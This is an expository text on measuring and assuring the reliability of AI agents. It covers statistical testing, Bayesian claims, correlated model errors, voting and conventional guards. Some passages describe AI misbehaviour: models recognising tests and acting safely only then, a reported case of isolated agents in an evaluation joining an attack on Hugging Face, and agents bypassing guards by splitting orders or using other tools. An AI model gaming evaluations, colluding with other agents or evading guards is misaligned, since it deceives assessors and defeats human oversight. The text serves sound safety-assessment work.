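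Whether one failure a day is tolerable depends on what the failures are. If nearly all are payments made a day late, the company may accept them. If one failure in a thousand sends a large sum irrecoverably to the wrong account, the company should expect such a loss about once every 1,000 days. To limit these losses to one per century at the same volume, it would need to reduce their probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per invoice.

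## How much testing a target demands

To confirm by observation that its agent causes fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁹ irrecoverable losses per invoice, a company would need to see it process about a billion invoices in a row without a loss. At 10,000 invoices a day, that would take about 270 years. Looser targets need far fewer trials.

### Three divided by the target

An agent that fails independently with probability p on each trial has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n trials without a failure, the same formula as for the steps of a task. If that chance is 5% or less, a tester who sees n clean trials can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

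n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For 99% confidence the number is about 4.6/p. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the same rule to work out how much failure-free operation each safety integrity level needs. The annex to IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce asks for ten times as much, because it starts from the strict end of each band.

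| Level | Loosest failure probability in the band | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | IEC 61508 annex, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 | 44 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 300,000 |

For a system that works continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. Demonstrating aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the system.

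A tester who wants to allow one failure has to plan for about 4.7/p trials, and for two failures about 6.3/p. Requiring no failures takes fewer trials but rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on one trial in 2,000 has half the failure rate that a target of 10⁻³ allows, yet it would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail on no more than about one trial in 58,000.

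### Why testers can't measure flight software at 10⁻⁹

For their flight-control target of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a crude estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Fault-tolerant flight computers are also so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

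Testing would still take too long if testers fixed bugs as they found them. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the flight-control target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

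The wait between failures grows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

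They also asked what a tester is entitled to believe after a period t₀ without failures. Their answer is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates that belief with the test results. For a tester with no prior opinion, the probability that the system survives a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without failure justify even odds of another thousand without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. If the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure and the budget allows only a thousand hours of testing, the tester's confidence that the system meets the requirement must come almost entirely from what they believed before the test.

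A developer's good record can't easily justify such a strong belief. If a development method has met an ultra-high target in all n of its past projects, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

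### Slow systems that can be tested quickly

The same paper that made the case for infeasibility contains a table that is much more encouraging for agents. If testing one input takes time R, the system receives K inputs per unit of time in use, and it may fail with probability P over a mission of length t, the expected time to the first failure on test is

R × K × t / P

A system that receives few inputs may fail on a larger share of them and still meet its target. Testers can also run those inputs one after another without waiting for them to arrive at their normal pace. Butler and Finelli kept the flight-control target and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second:

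| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time on one machine |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They called the table optimistic because nobody can slow a flight-control system to one input a day, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check every answer. But they accepted that testers could measure even ultra-high reliability in a very slow system if it ran quickly during tests. They set this case aside because such systems don't control anything in real time.

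Many agents fit that description, but their tasks take far longer than a tenth of a second. If a task takes ten minutes and arrives once a day, the 1.32 years in the table becomes about 7,900 years. Unlike a maker of flight computers, an agent's developer can run 10,000 copies at once, which cuts the testing time to under ten months. The test would still require more than 400 million tasks, or three times as many for 95% confidence. At an assumed price of one dollar a task, the larger test would cost more than a billion dollars.

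Testing for the lower SIL bands is affordable. A hundred copies of an agent could finish 2,995 ten-minute tasks in five hours for about $3,000, and 29,956 tasks in about two days for $30,000. If sample size were the only requirement, a developer could support a failure probability per demand in SIL 1, 2 or 3, and even at the least strict end of SIL 4.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers let testers of conventional software simulate far more operation than was possible when they wrote their 1993 paper. Other researchers had credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They argued that once testers can easily run many trials, the main doubts are whether the test equipment behaves like the real environment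 and whether the oracle, the person or program that judges each result, can be trusted.

### The case for a rough number

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued for measuring what can be measured. At Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Ashmore worked, a simple automated rig ran 320 test cases a second per processor core on a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, one core would take about four hours to run the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence. Without the oracle, which checks whether each result is correct, the algorithm ran about a million cases a second. Checking the results therefore took some 3,000 times as long as producing them, even for a small program with a formal specification.

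Ashmore wanted a failure rate for software because omitting or inventing one can misdirect spending. In his example, a system fails if a software function and a mechanical device both fail, or if a separate component fails. The mechanical device has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the separate component has one of 10⁻⁵. Engineers sometimes enter an absurdly low rate for software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the separate component look like the main danger. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and mechanical device fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the separate component, and should be improved first. An estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for this decision.

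Ashmore's disagreement with Butler and Finelli is smaller than their papers' titles suggest. Butler and Finelli wrote about real-time systems with targets below 10⁻⁷ per hour, while Ashmore wrote about software that answers separate demands. He accepted that a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour for real-time software would require 4.61 million hours of testing, which he thought barely plausible. An agent that does separate tasks is closer to the software Ashmore wrote about, as long as its trials meet the conditions that the arithmetic assumes.

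### Conditions for a valid trial

Ladkin and Littlewood defend statistical evaluation of software but set strict conditions for it. Each trial must start from a known initial state, and nothing may carry over from earlier trials. The probability of failure must stay constant, the inputs must have exactly the same distribution as in use, and the tester must detect every failure. They wrote partly to stop developers from simply collecting operating hours and "plugging in the numbers". In their example, a hypothetical client has 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system, apparently more than enough for SIL 3. But a single trial of an operating system runs from start-up to shutdown and includes every input in between, a sequence that will almost certainly never recur.

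Reactor protection software can meet these conditions because it reacts to a short burst of readings and then resets. An agent comes close if it starts every task with an empty memory and a fresh copy of its database. Ladkin and Littlewood assume deterministic programs, but the 3/p rule also holds with random sampling, provided the tasks are independent and the overall failure probability stays constant. The rule no longer holds if the agent's memory lasts from one task to the next or if earlier runs have altered a shared database.

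Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running in parallel for an hour each provide no evidence about the second hour. Similarly, a developer who tests an agent on 30,000 ten-minute tasks learns little about how it would perform over a week without a reset.

### Test tasks unlike real ones

A small difference between test and use can invalidate the test result. Some critical programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs, and in that mode they stop doing their normal job. As Ladkin and Littlewood explain, the supplier's operating records won't usually include that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the program will occasionally fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the supplier's.

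The environment can matter as much as the inputs. In another case, a developer had tried to avoid any dependency on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that its software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. An agent's hidden dependencies might include a search engine's ranking or the layout of a supplier's website.

One cautious way to handle a doubtful assumption, which Littlewood and Strigini describe, is to suppose that the system always fails when the assumption is false. If a share u of real tasks is of a kind that the test left out, the approximate upper limit on the failure probability after n clean trials is

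(1 − u) × 3/n + u

With u at 1%, the limit stays above 1% however many trials the tester runs, so the evidence can't support SIL 2. To support SIL 3, the tester would have to show that fewer than one in a thousand real tasks are of a kind missing from the test. That might be possible for the depot's sorting agent, since its requests arrive on a standard form, but almost certainly not for an assistant whose users can type anything.

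### Unreliable judges and wrong answer keys

If the judge misses some failures, each clean trial is weaker evidence of reliability, so the tester needs more trials. A judge that catches a share c of failures raises the number needed for a target failure rate p to about 3/(c × p). For a target of 10⁻³, a judge that catches 80% of failures raises it from 2,995 to about 3,740. That increase is manageable, but the calculation assumes the judge is equally likely to miss every kind of failure. If the judge never detects payments to a look-alike account, running more trials will not reveal them.

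False alarms make an agent look less reliable than it is. If a judge wrongly failed one good result in a thousand, a flawless agent would have only a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials in a row. Rechecking the flagged cases helps only if the answer key is right, and 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had errors in their answer keys or elsewhere.

Human judges cost far more than the runs. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read each run, reviewing 2,995 runs takes about 500 hours, and reviewing 29,956 takes about 5,000, or nearly three years of one person's working time. Ashmore could automate the judging because his algorithm had a formal specification. Few agent tasks have one, so a developer who wants large samples has to use language models as judges and measure their error rates too.

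### Models that can recognise a test

A pressure valve responds to a test as it would to a real surge, but software can detect a test and behave differently. Volkswagen engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model could learn similar behaviour in training, because its input can include signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a customer database with only five entries.

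Suppose a model recognises 90% of test tasks and behaves safely in all of those because it recognises them. Of 2,995 clean trials, only about 300 are then evidence of how it behaves in use, which is enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. The tester can't tell which trials these are or how many there are. If the model recognises every test, the clean record provides no evidence of how it behaves in use.

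AISI raised this possibility about its own simulated supply-chain attacks. Testers can make a test harder to recognize by replaying real tasks in a copy of the operator's systems, but a replay can't respond as live people and websites would. Counting failures in live use avoids the problem altogether, but it means letting the failures happen.

### Updates that restart the count

A failure-free record applies only to the version tested, so even a repair restarts the count unless testers can justify keeping the earlier results. Daniels and Tudor note that ten thousand hours with ten failures, all since fixed, are much weaker evidence of reliability than ten thousand hours with none, because more faults of the same sort probably remain. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it could make the program.

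This rule makes it hard to collect enough evidence from live use. An agent that handles 100 tasks a day needs 300 days to complete 30,000. If its supplier replaces the model every three months, the count restarts each time and never reaches 30,000. Laboratory tests are quick enough to repeat for each version. But once developers have studied the failures on a set of test tasks and adjusted the agent to pass them, those tasks no longer represent the ones the agent hasn't seen. A fair retest therefore needs new tasks and new answer keys.

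### Twenty-six tasks, run five times

Published agent evaluations are small by these standards. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the 26 usable airline tasks, for 130 runs per model. None of the models came close to a perfect record. If one had completed all 130 runs without a failure, the 3/p rule would put its failure probability below 2.3% with 95% confidence, treating the runs as independent.

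Five runs of one task are not five tasks drawn from an airline's workload. For an agent that always passes or always fails a given task, the four repeats add nothing, and the sample is 26. The exact upper limit is then 10.9%, which misses even SIL 1, since that level needs 29 clean trials. A standard correction from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the effective number of trials is roughly

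130 / (1 + 4ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the 130 runs provide about as much information as 43 independent runs. Repeats are still useful for measuring consistency, but new tasks are a better use of money for a developer who wants to lower the limit on the failure rate.

An agent that passed all of the 165 tasks from GAIA would have an upper limit of 1.8% on its failure rate. Passing all 228 tasks in METR's newer suite would give a limit of 1.3%. Either result would support SIL 1 but not SIL 2. Even these limits assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, but benchmark designers choose tasks that are interesting, hard or easy to score.

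### Combining evidence from related tasks

Several methods try to get more out of a limited number of trials. HIP-LLM, from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, pools results from related kinds of work. It divides a model's tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and treats success in one domain as uninformative about another. Within a domain, it treats subdomains such as Python and C++ as related. If θ is the probability of success in a subdomain, and the model succeeds on C of N test tasks, then

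C ~ Binomial(N, θ)

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

Here μ is the expected success rate across the domain, and ν measures how closely the subdomains cluster around it. The fewer test results a subdomain has, the more its estimate depends on results from the other subdomains. The method then weights the subdomains and domains by their share of expected use. Because people disagree about prior beliefs, it accepts a range of them and returns a range of answers.

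Suppose a model has passed all 299 tasks it was given in a single domain. If an assessor initially considered every success rate equally likely, the probability that the model passes the next m tasks is 300/(300 + m), which is Littlewood and Strigini's formula with tasks in place of hours. For the next 100 tasks, that is 75%. If the assessor also accepts other priors, Beta(α, β) with α and β anywhere from 1 to 3, the probability can be as low as 42%. The choice of prior still makes a large difference after 299 passes, and reporting only the pass rate would hide this.

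In experiments on several benchmark datasets, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that the method gave a fuller picture than existing approaches. But pooling can hide a weakness in one kind of task. The refund agent, for example, always fails on gift-card orders but does well on all other refunds. If testers saw only two or three gift-card orders, the model would pull its estimate for those orders towards the agent's good record on the rest.

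The method assumes that tasks are independent, and its designers acknowledge that agentic workflows break this assumption when memory or tool use links one outcome to the next. Their definition of a task allows a whole sequence of related prompts, so a complete agent run from a fresh start could count as one trial. The method still does not cover agents that remember past customers or alter one another's files.

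### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The 3/p rule counts a trial in which the agent almost failed the same as one in which it was never close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses the difference between such trials. For each request in a test set, it estimates the failure probability q(x), here the probability that the model will produce a specified harmful behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest in the sample grows predictably with the number of requests, so it can be extrapolated to a much larger number. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested.

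If that worked for agents, a few thousand tasks could provide information about a few million. The extrapolation assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set, so it doesn't account for an unfamiliar kind of task or an attacker who searches for the worst input. It is also harder to apply to long tasks. Estimating a small failure probability for one short answer takes little compute, but for an agent it may take many complete runs of the same task, each with hundreds of steps. Butler and Finelli warned more generally that a reliability model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at very low ones, and that no feasible experiment can check whether it is.

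### Adding expert judgement to a short test

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer trials. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how much weight to give that prior trust, using an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. Experts find it hard to describe everything they believe about a failure probability, so they state only that, with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure on demand is no more than y. The method then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

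Before any testing, the most pessimistic assumption is that the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ can claim only about 10⁻², because the 1% of doubt could add as much as 10⁻² by itself. To claim 10⁻³, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁴.

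A few demands without a failure change this quickly, because a system that always fails would have failed on the first one. After 50 such demands, the expert with 99% confidence can claim a failure probability of 5.73 × 10⁻⁴. The same calculation gives about 1.3 × 10⁻³ for an expert with 90% confidence, while someone who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would estimate 1 in 52, or about 2%. These differences come almost entirely from what the experts believed before testing, so the result is no better justified than those beliefs.

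More testing can never bring the claimed failure probability below the expert's original 5 × 10⁻⁴, because the method assumes the true value is no better than that. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor if the expert also gives some probability that the system has no faults. An expert might do that for a small program with a proof of correctness, but is unlikely to for an agent that gives different answers to the same question. It is also unclear what could justify 99% confidence in an agent before testing. Assessors of conventional software can examine the development process and analyse the code, but they can't read through a model's weights in the same way.

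In the early 1990s, British regulators licensing the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to decide how much confidence in its protection software was enough. The original safety case required the software in the reactor's primary protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. As Bishop and colleagues recount, nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system, whose designers could make a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the looser figure based on the development process and analysis of the code, and representative testing later supported it with high confidence.

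## Redundancy, voting and independent safeguards

The second protection system at Sizewell B is an example of redundancy, in which two or more channels do the same job and the job fails only if every channel fails. Redundancy seems easy to add for agents, since an operator can start a second copy in seconds.

### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose a company has two agents check every invoice and pays only if both approve. Each agent approves one in 100 bad invoices. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a bad invoice with probability 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴.

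Now suppose 10% of each agent's mistakes have a cause that also misleads the other agent, such as a wrong entry in the supplier database. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction β and estimate the pair's failure probability as

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10⁻² and β = 0.1, that comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 10⁻³. The second agent has reduced wrong payments by a factor of nine, not 100. A third agent exposed to the same cause adds almost nothing:

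| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |

Hardware designers keep β small by giving each channel its own power supply, casing and electrical isolation. Copies of an agent share weights and often instructions and data, and they may also influence one another. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

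### Programs from separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Identical copies of a program contain identical bugs, so some engineers proposed having separate teams each write their own version, hoping they would make different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written from one specification. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the main results. Each program ran on a million inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while independent programs with the same average failure rate would have failed together on no more than about 170. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

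Programs written separately can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail on half of the hardest 1% of inputs and on 0.5% of the rest. Each then fails on about 1% of inputs overall. Both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or about 0.25% of all inputs, which is 25 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

Separate development still helps. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that taking the majority answer of three programs brought considerable benefits on average even in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They also cite aircraft flight controls and railway signalling systems that use diverse software and have proved very reliable. But an assessor can't multiply the individual failure probabilities and claim the product as the failure probability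 of the whole system.

Testing can't justify multiplying failure probabilities as if failures were independent when the rates are very low. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million. At one input a second, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the programs fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² if they don't. In another example, each program fails once in 10⁵ hours and coincident failures occur once in 10⁷ hours. A tester could run the system for a century, see no coincident failure, assume independence and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

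### Mistakes that language models share

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-choice question, they would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both.

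*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This undermines the common safeguard of having one model review another's work.

Given the 60% figure, a system that calls a person whenever two models disagree would miss three in five of the cases in which both models are wrong. The figure doesn't show how often both models are wrong, and it comes from multiple-choice questions. Two agents on a long task can be wrong in many more ways, so they might disagree more often.

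When the reliability target is moderate, an operator can measure how often two agents fail on the same task. If each agent fails on 1% of tasks, we would expect 0.3 joint failures in 3,000 tasks if the failures are independent, and about three if 10% of each agent's failures have a common cause. A few thousand shared tasks can therefore expose a serious overlap. Flight-software engineers can't run such a test for a target of 10⁻⁹, but most companies that deploy agents would be satisfied with a much looser target.

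### Voting on a million small steps

Errors that vary from run to run are easier to remove, even with copies of a single model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a long version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

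The MAKER system treats every move as a separate job. A fresh call to the model receives only the information needed for that move and returns the move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes. It also discards badly formatted answers, since formatting errors may be a sign of faulty reasoning.

If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right one wins the vote with probability

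P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The vote takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average. The table shows the smallest lead, calculated from these formulas, that gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed (k) | Chance that every move is right | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% | 4 |
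| 90% | 8 | 97.6% | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 95.9% | 210 |

A model that is 99% accurate per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves without voting. With voting, about four million calls should be enough for the whole puzzle. The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of six instead of four. MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough.

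The method works only if the right answer is the model's most likely answer at every step. Suppose that at one position the model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. Voting until one move leads by four would then pick the right move only about one time in six. Voting therefore helps Agent A, whose errors are random, but hurts any agent like Agent B, which always gets certain inputs wrong. MAKER's success suggests that such positions are very rare in the Towers of Hanoi, where every move calls for the same kind of decision, whereas a million steps of office work would vary much more.

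The votes also have to be comparable. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly. This works for "move disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 2", but two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model decide which answers are equivalent, but an error in that model would affect every vote. Someone also has to divide the job into small steps beforehand, and they leave open how to find a good division automatically.

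They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to study how error correction scales. The jobs that best suit the method tend to be those that conventional software can nearly do already. Choosing which supplier to trust is a poor candidate, but copying an account number from a scanned invoice is a good one, because there is one right answer and the voting can finish before any money moves.

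### Resting the claim on a guard

Even with voting, the reliability claim still depends on the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody understands the inside of a large model well enough to show that it lacks dangerous faults, and that testing alone can't make up for this when failures must be very rare. They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and basing the claim on a guard, a simpler conventional program that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.

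A clear example is an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A machine-learning system can fly it without restriction inside that block. An ordinary navigation system tracks its position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it reaches the boundary. The claim that the aircraft stays inside then depends on two pieces of equipment that engineers know how to assess.

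A theorem by Littlewood and Rushby shows how much a guard like this can add. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all. The probability that both fail on a given demand then satisfies

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The formula can multiply the probability that channel A fails by the probability that channel B contains a fault, because whether B contains a fault was settled when its developers finished it and doesn't depend on the input. It assumes the worst case, that a faulty B fails every time A does. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities usually isn't valid, because a hard input can make two imperfect programs fail together.

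Suppose the planning agent produces an oversized fuel order without an officer's approval once in every 100 orders, and an assessor judges there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the program that blocks such orders has any fault that could let one through. The probability that a given order is oversized, unapproved and sent is then at most 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent's test record no longer applies, but the evidence for the blocking program still does, so the limit would rise only to 10⁻³ even if the new model got every order wrong.

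The 10⁻⁵ combines a 99.9% chance that the program never lets a bad order through with a 0.1% chance that it lets through as many as one order in 100, so it is not a steady rate of one bad order in 100,000. If the program has a fault, every depot that installs it would get the same one. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a judgement, although not an unreasonable one for a few dozen lines of code. Rushby's rough estimate for the most rigorously developed aircraft software was one in 10,000.

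An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Burns and Littlewood separate uncertainty in the world, where the two failure probabilities can be multiplied, from an assessor's uncertainty about those probabilities, where multiplying may not be valid. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the requirements are sound, in which case both probabilities are 10⁻³. If the requirements are flawed, the agent's is 10⁻² and the guard's is 10⁻¹. Multiplying the agent's average probability by the guard's gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵, but averaging the product over the two cases gives about 10⁻⁴, five times higher.

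Burns and Littlewood argue that this link can be weak if the evidence for each channel is of a different kind. Their example is a control system that must never miss a deadline. Engineers measure how long the full-featured channel takes to run and use mathematical analysis to show that a stripped-down channel always finishes on time. Burns and Littlewood assume that the deadlines are right, because a deadline that is too lax would defeat both channels. Similarly, a fuel limit set too high would defeat both an agent and its guard.

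### What a guard can check

A guard can enforce a rule only if it has a trustworthy source for the facts the rule depends on. Such sources usually exist for position, speed, spending and permissions. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard needs no machine learning to perceive the situation or respond to it. A self-driving car rarely qualifies, because a guard that forbids hitting pedestrians must first recognise them, which takes machine learning, and engineers can't yet provide strong assurance for learned perception.

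| What the agent produces | What a conventional guard can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | Amount, approved payee, daily total, account number against the supplier record | Whether the supplier did the work |
| A robot's movement | Boundary, speed, force | Whether the shape ahead is a person |
| Program code | Whether it passes tests or meets a formally stated property | Whether that property is what the user wanted |
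| Notes of a medical consultation | Whether each drug exists and the dose is in the normal range | Whether the doctor prescribed it |
| A research summary | Whether the cited documents exist and the quotations match | Whether the documents are right, or an important one is missing |

The medical example is based on a real weakness in OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it can add phrases nobody spoke, which in medical records can produce wrong lists of prescribed drugs. An invented prescription for a common drug at a normal dose would pass every check in the table. A second model could compare the notes with the recording, but it might also get the same passage wrong.

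Rules can also have gaps. An agent blocked from ordering 10,000 litres of fuel might place five orders for 2,000 litres each, so the guard needs a limit on the running total as well as on each order. The agent can also bypass the guard if it can reach the ordering system through another tool. Conventional safety engineers address this through partitioning, which separates the critical parts of a system so that nothing else can interfere with or bypass them.

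Blocking an action is not always safe either. A late payment usually does little harm, but blocking an order for ambulance fuel might do a lot. Emergency braking prevents some collisions and can cause others. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore favour several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift, and a shutdown system stops the reactor as a last resort. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes shutdowns rare enough to tolerate. A language model that reviews an agent's work could serve as the limitation system, catching most bad actions before a cruder program has to stop everything.

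They expect less from guardrails inside the model, such as safety training. These depend on the same understanding of the situation as the action they are meant to check, so an assessor can hardly argue that the two fail independently. Fixing each failure as it appears may not help much either. In an example from Philip Koopman, two systems each have a serious failure once in a million demands. One has 100 faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands, and the other has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, developers will have seen all the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second. A limit on spending or force works for both systems because it doesn't require knowing which fault caused the action.

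### Three layers in series

Some dangers can be checked only once the agent is at work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* bases its design on this. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, offer water and leave resting residents alone.

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot moves, and rejects one that enters a room during rest hours.
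- The operational layer compares sensor data with the robot's operational design domain, and blocks Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer works while the robot moves, stopping it when a resident steps into the corridor and limiting the force of its arm.

The paper argues that no single check can do all this, because the facts become available at different times. That is convincing for the robot, but the claim that three layers are necessary depends partly on how the paper defines a layer. If one program made all three checks in turn, the paper would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. Explicit boundaries matter in practice because assessors need them to test each layer separately.

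The layers are not redundant. Each covers a different danger, so all three must work, and a strong layer can't make up for a weak one. The lower bound for the chain of invoice agents therefore applies here too. If the user, operational and functional layers (U, O and F) work with the paper's illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the robot is safe with a probability of at least 0.77. A more informative formula multiplies the probability that each layer works given that the layers before it worked:

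P(safe) = P(U works) × P(O works, given U worked) × P(F works, given U and O worked)

With assumed values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. The later layers do better here because the user layer has already removed some troublesome plans. Even so, about one task in seven would be unsafe. For the simpler bound to guarantee 99.9%, each layer could fail on no more than about one task in 3,000.

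One of the paper's other bounds is wrong. The paper assumes a 0.02 probability that both layers in a pair fail together, adds this to 0.77 for each of the three pairs, and presents the result, 0.83, as a lower bound. Its own exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826. The 0.83 overstates safety because it leaves out a correction for cases in which all three layers fail. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 0.81. The assumed inputs also contradict one another, because two formulas that are exact for the same quantity give 0.826 and 0.857. These errors don't undermine the architecture, but an assessor shouldn't copy the numbers into a certificate.

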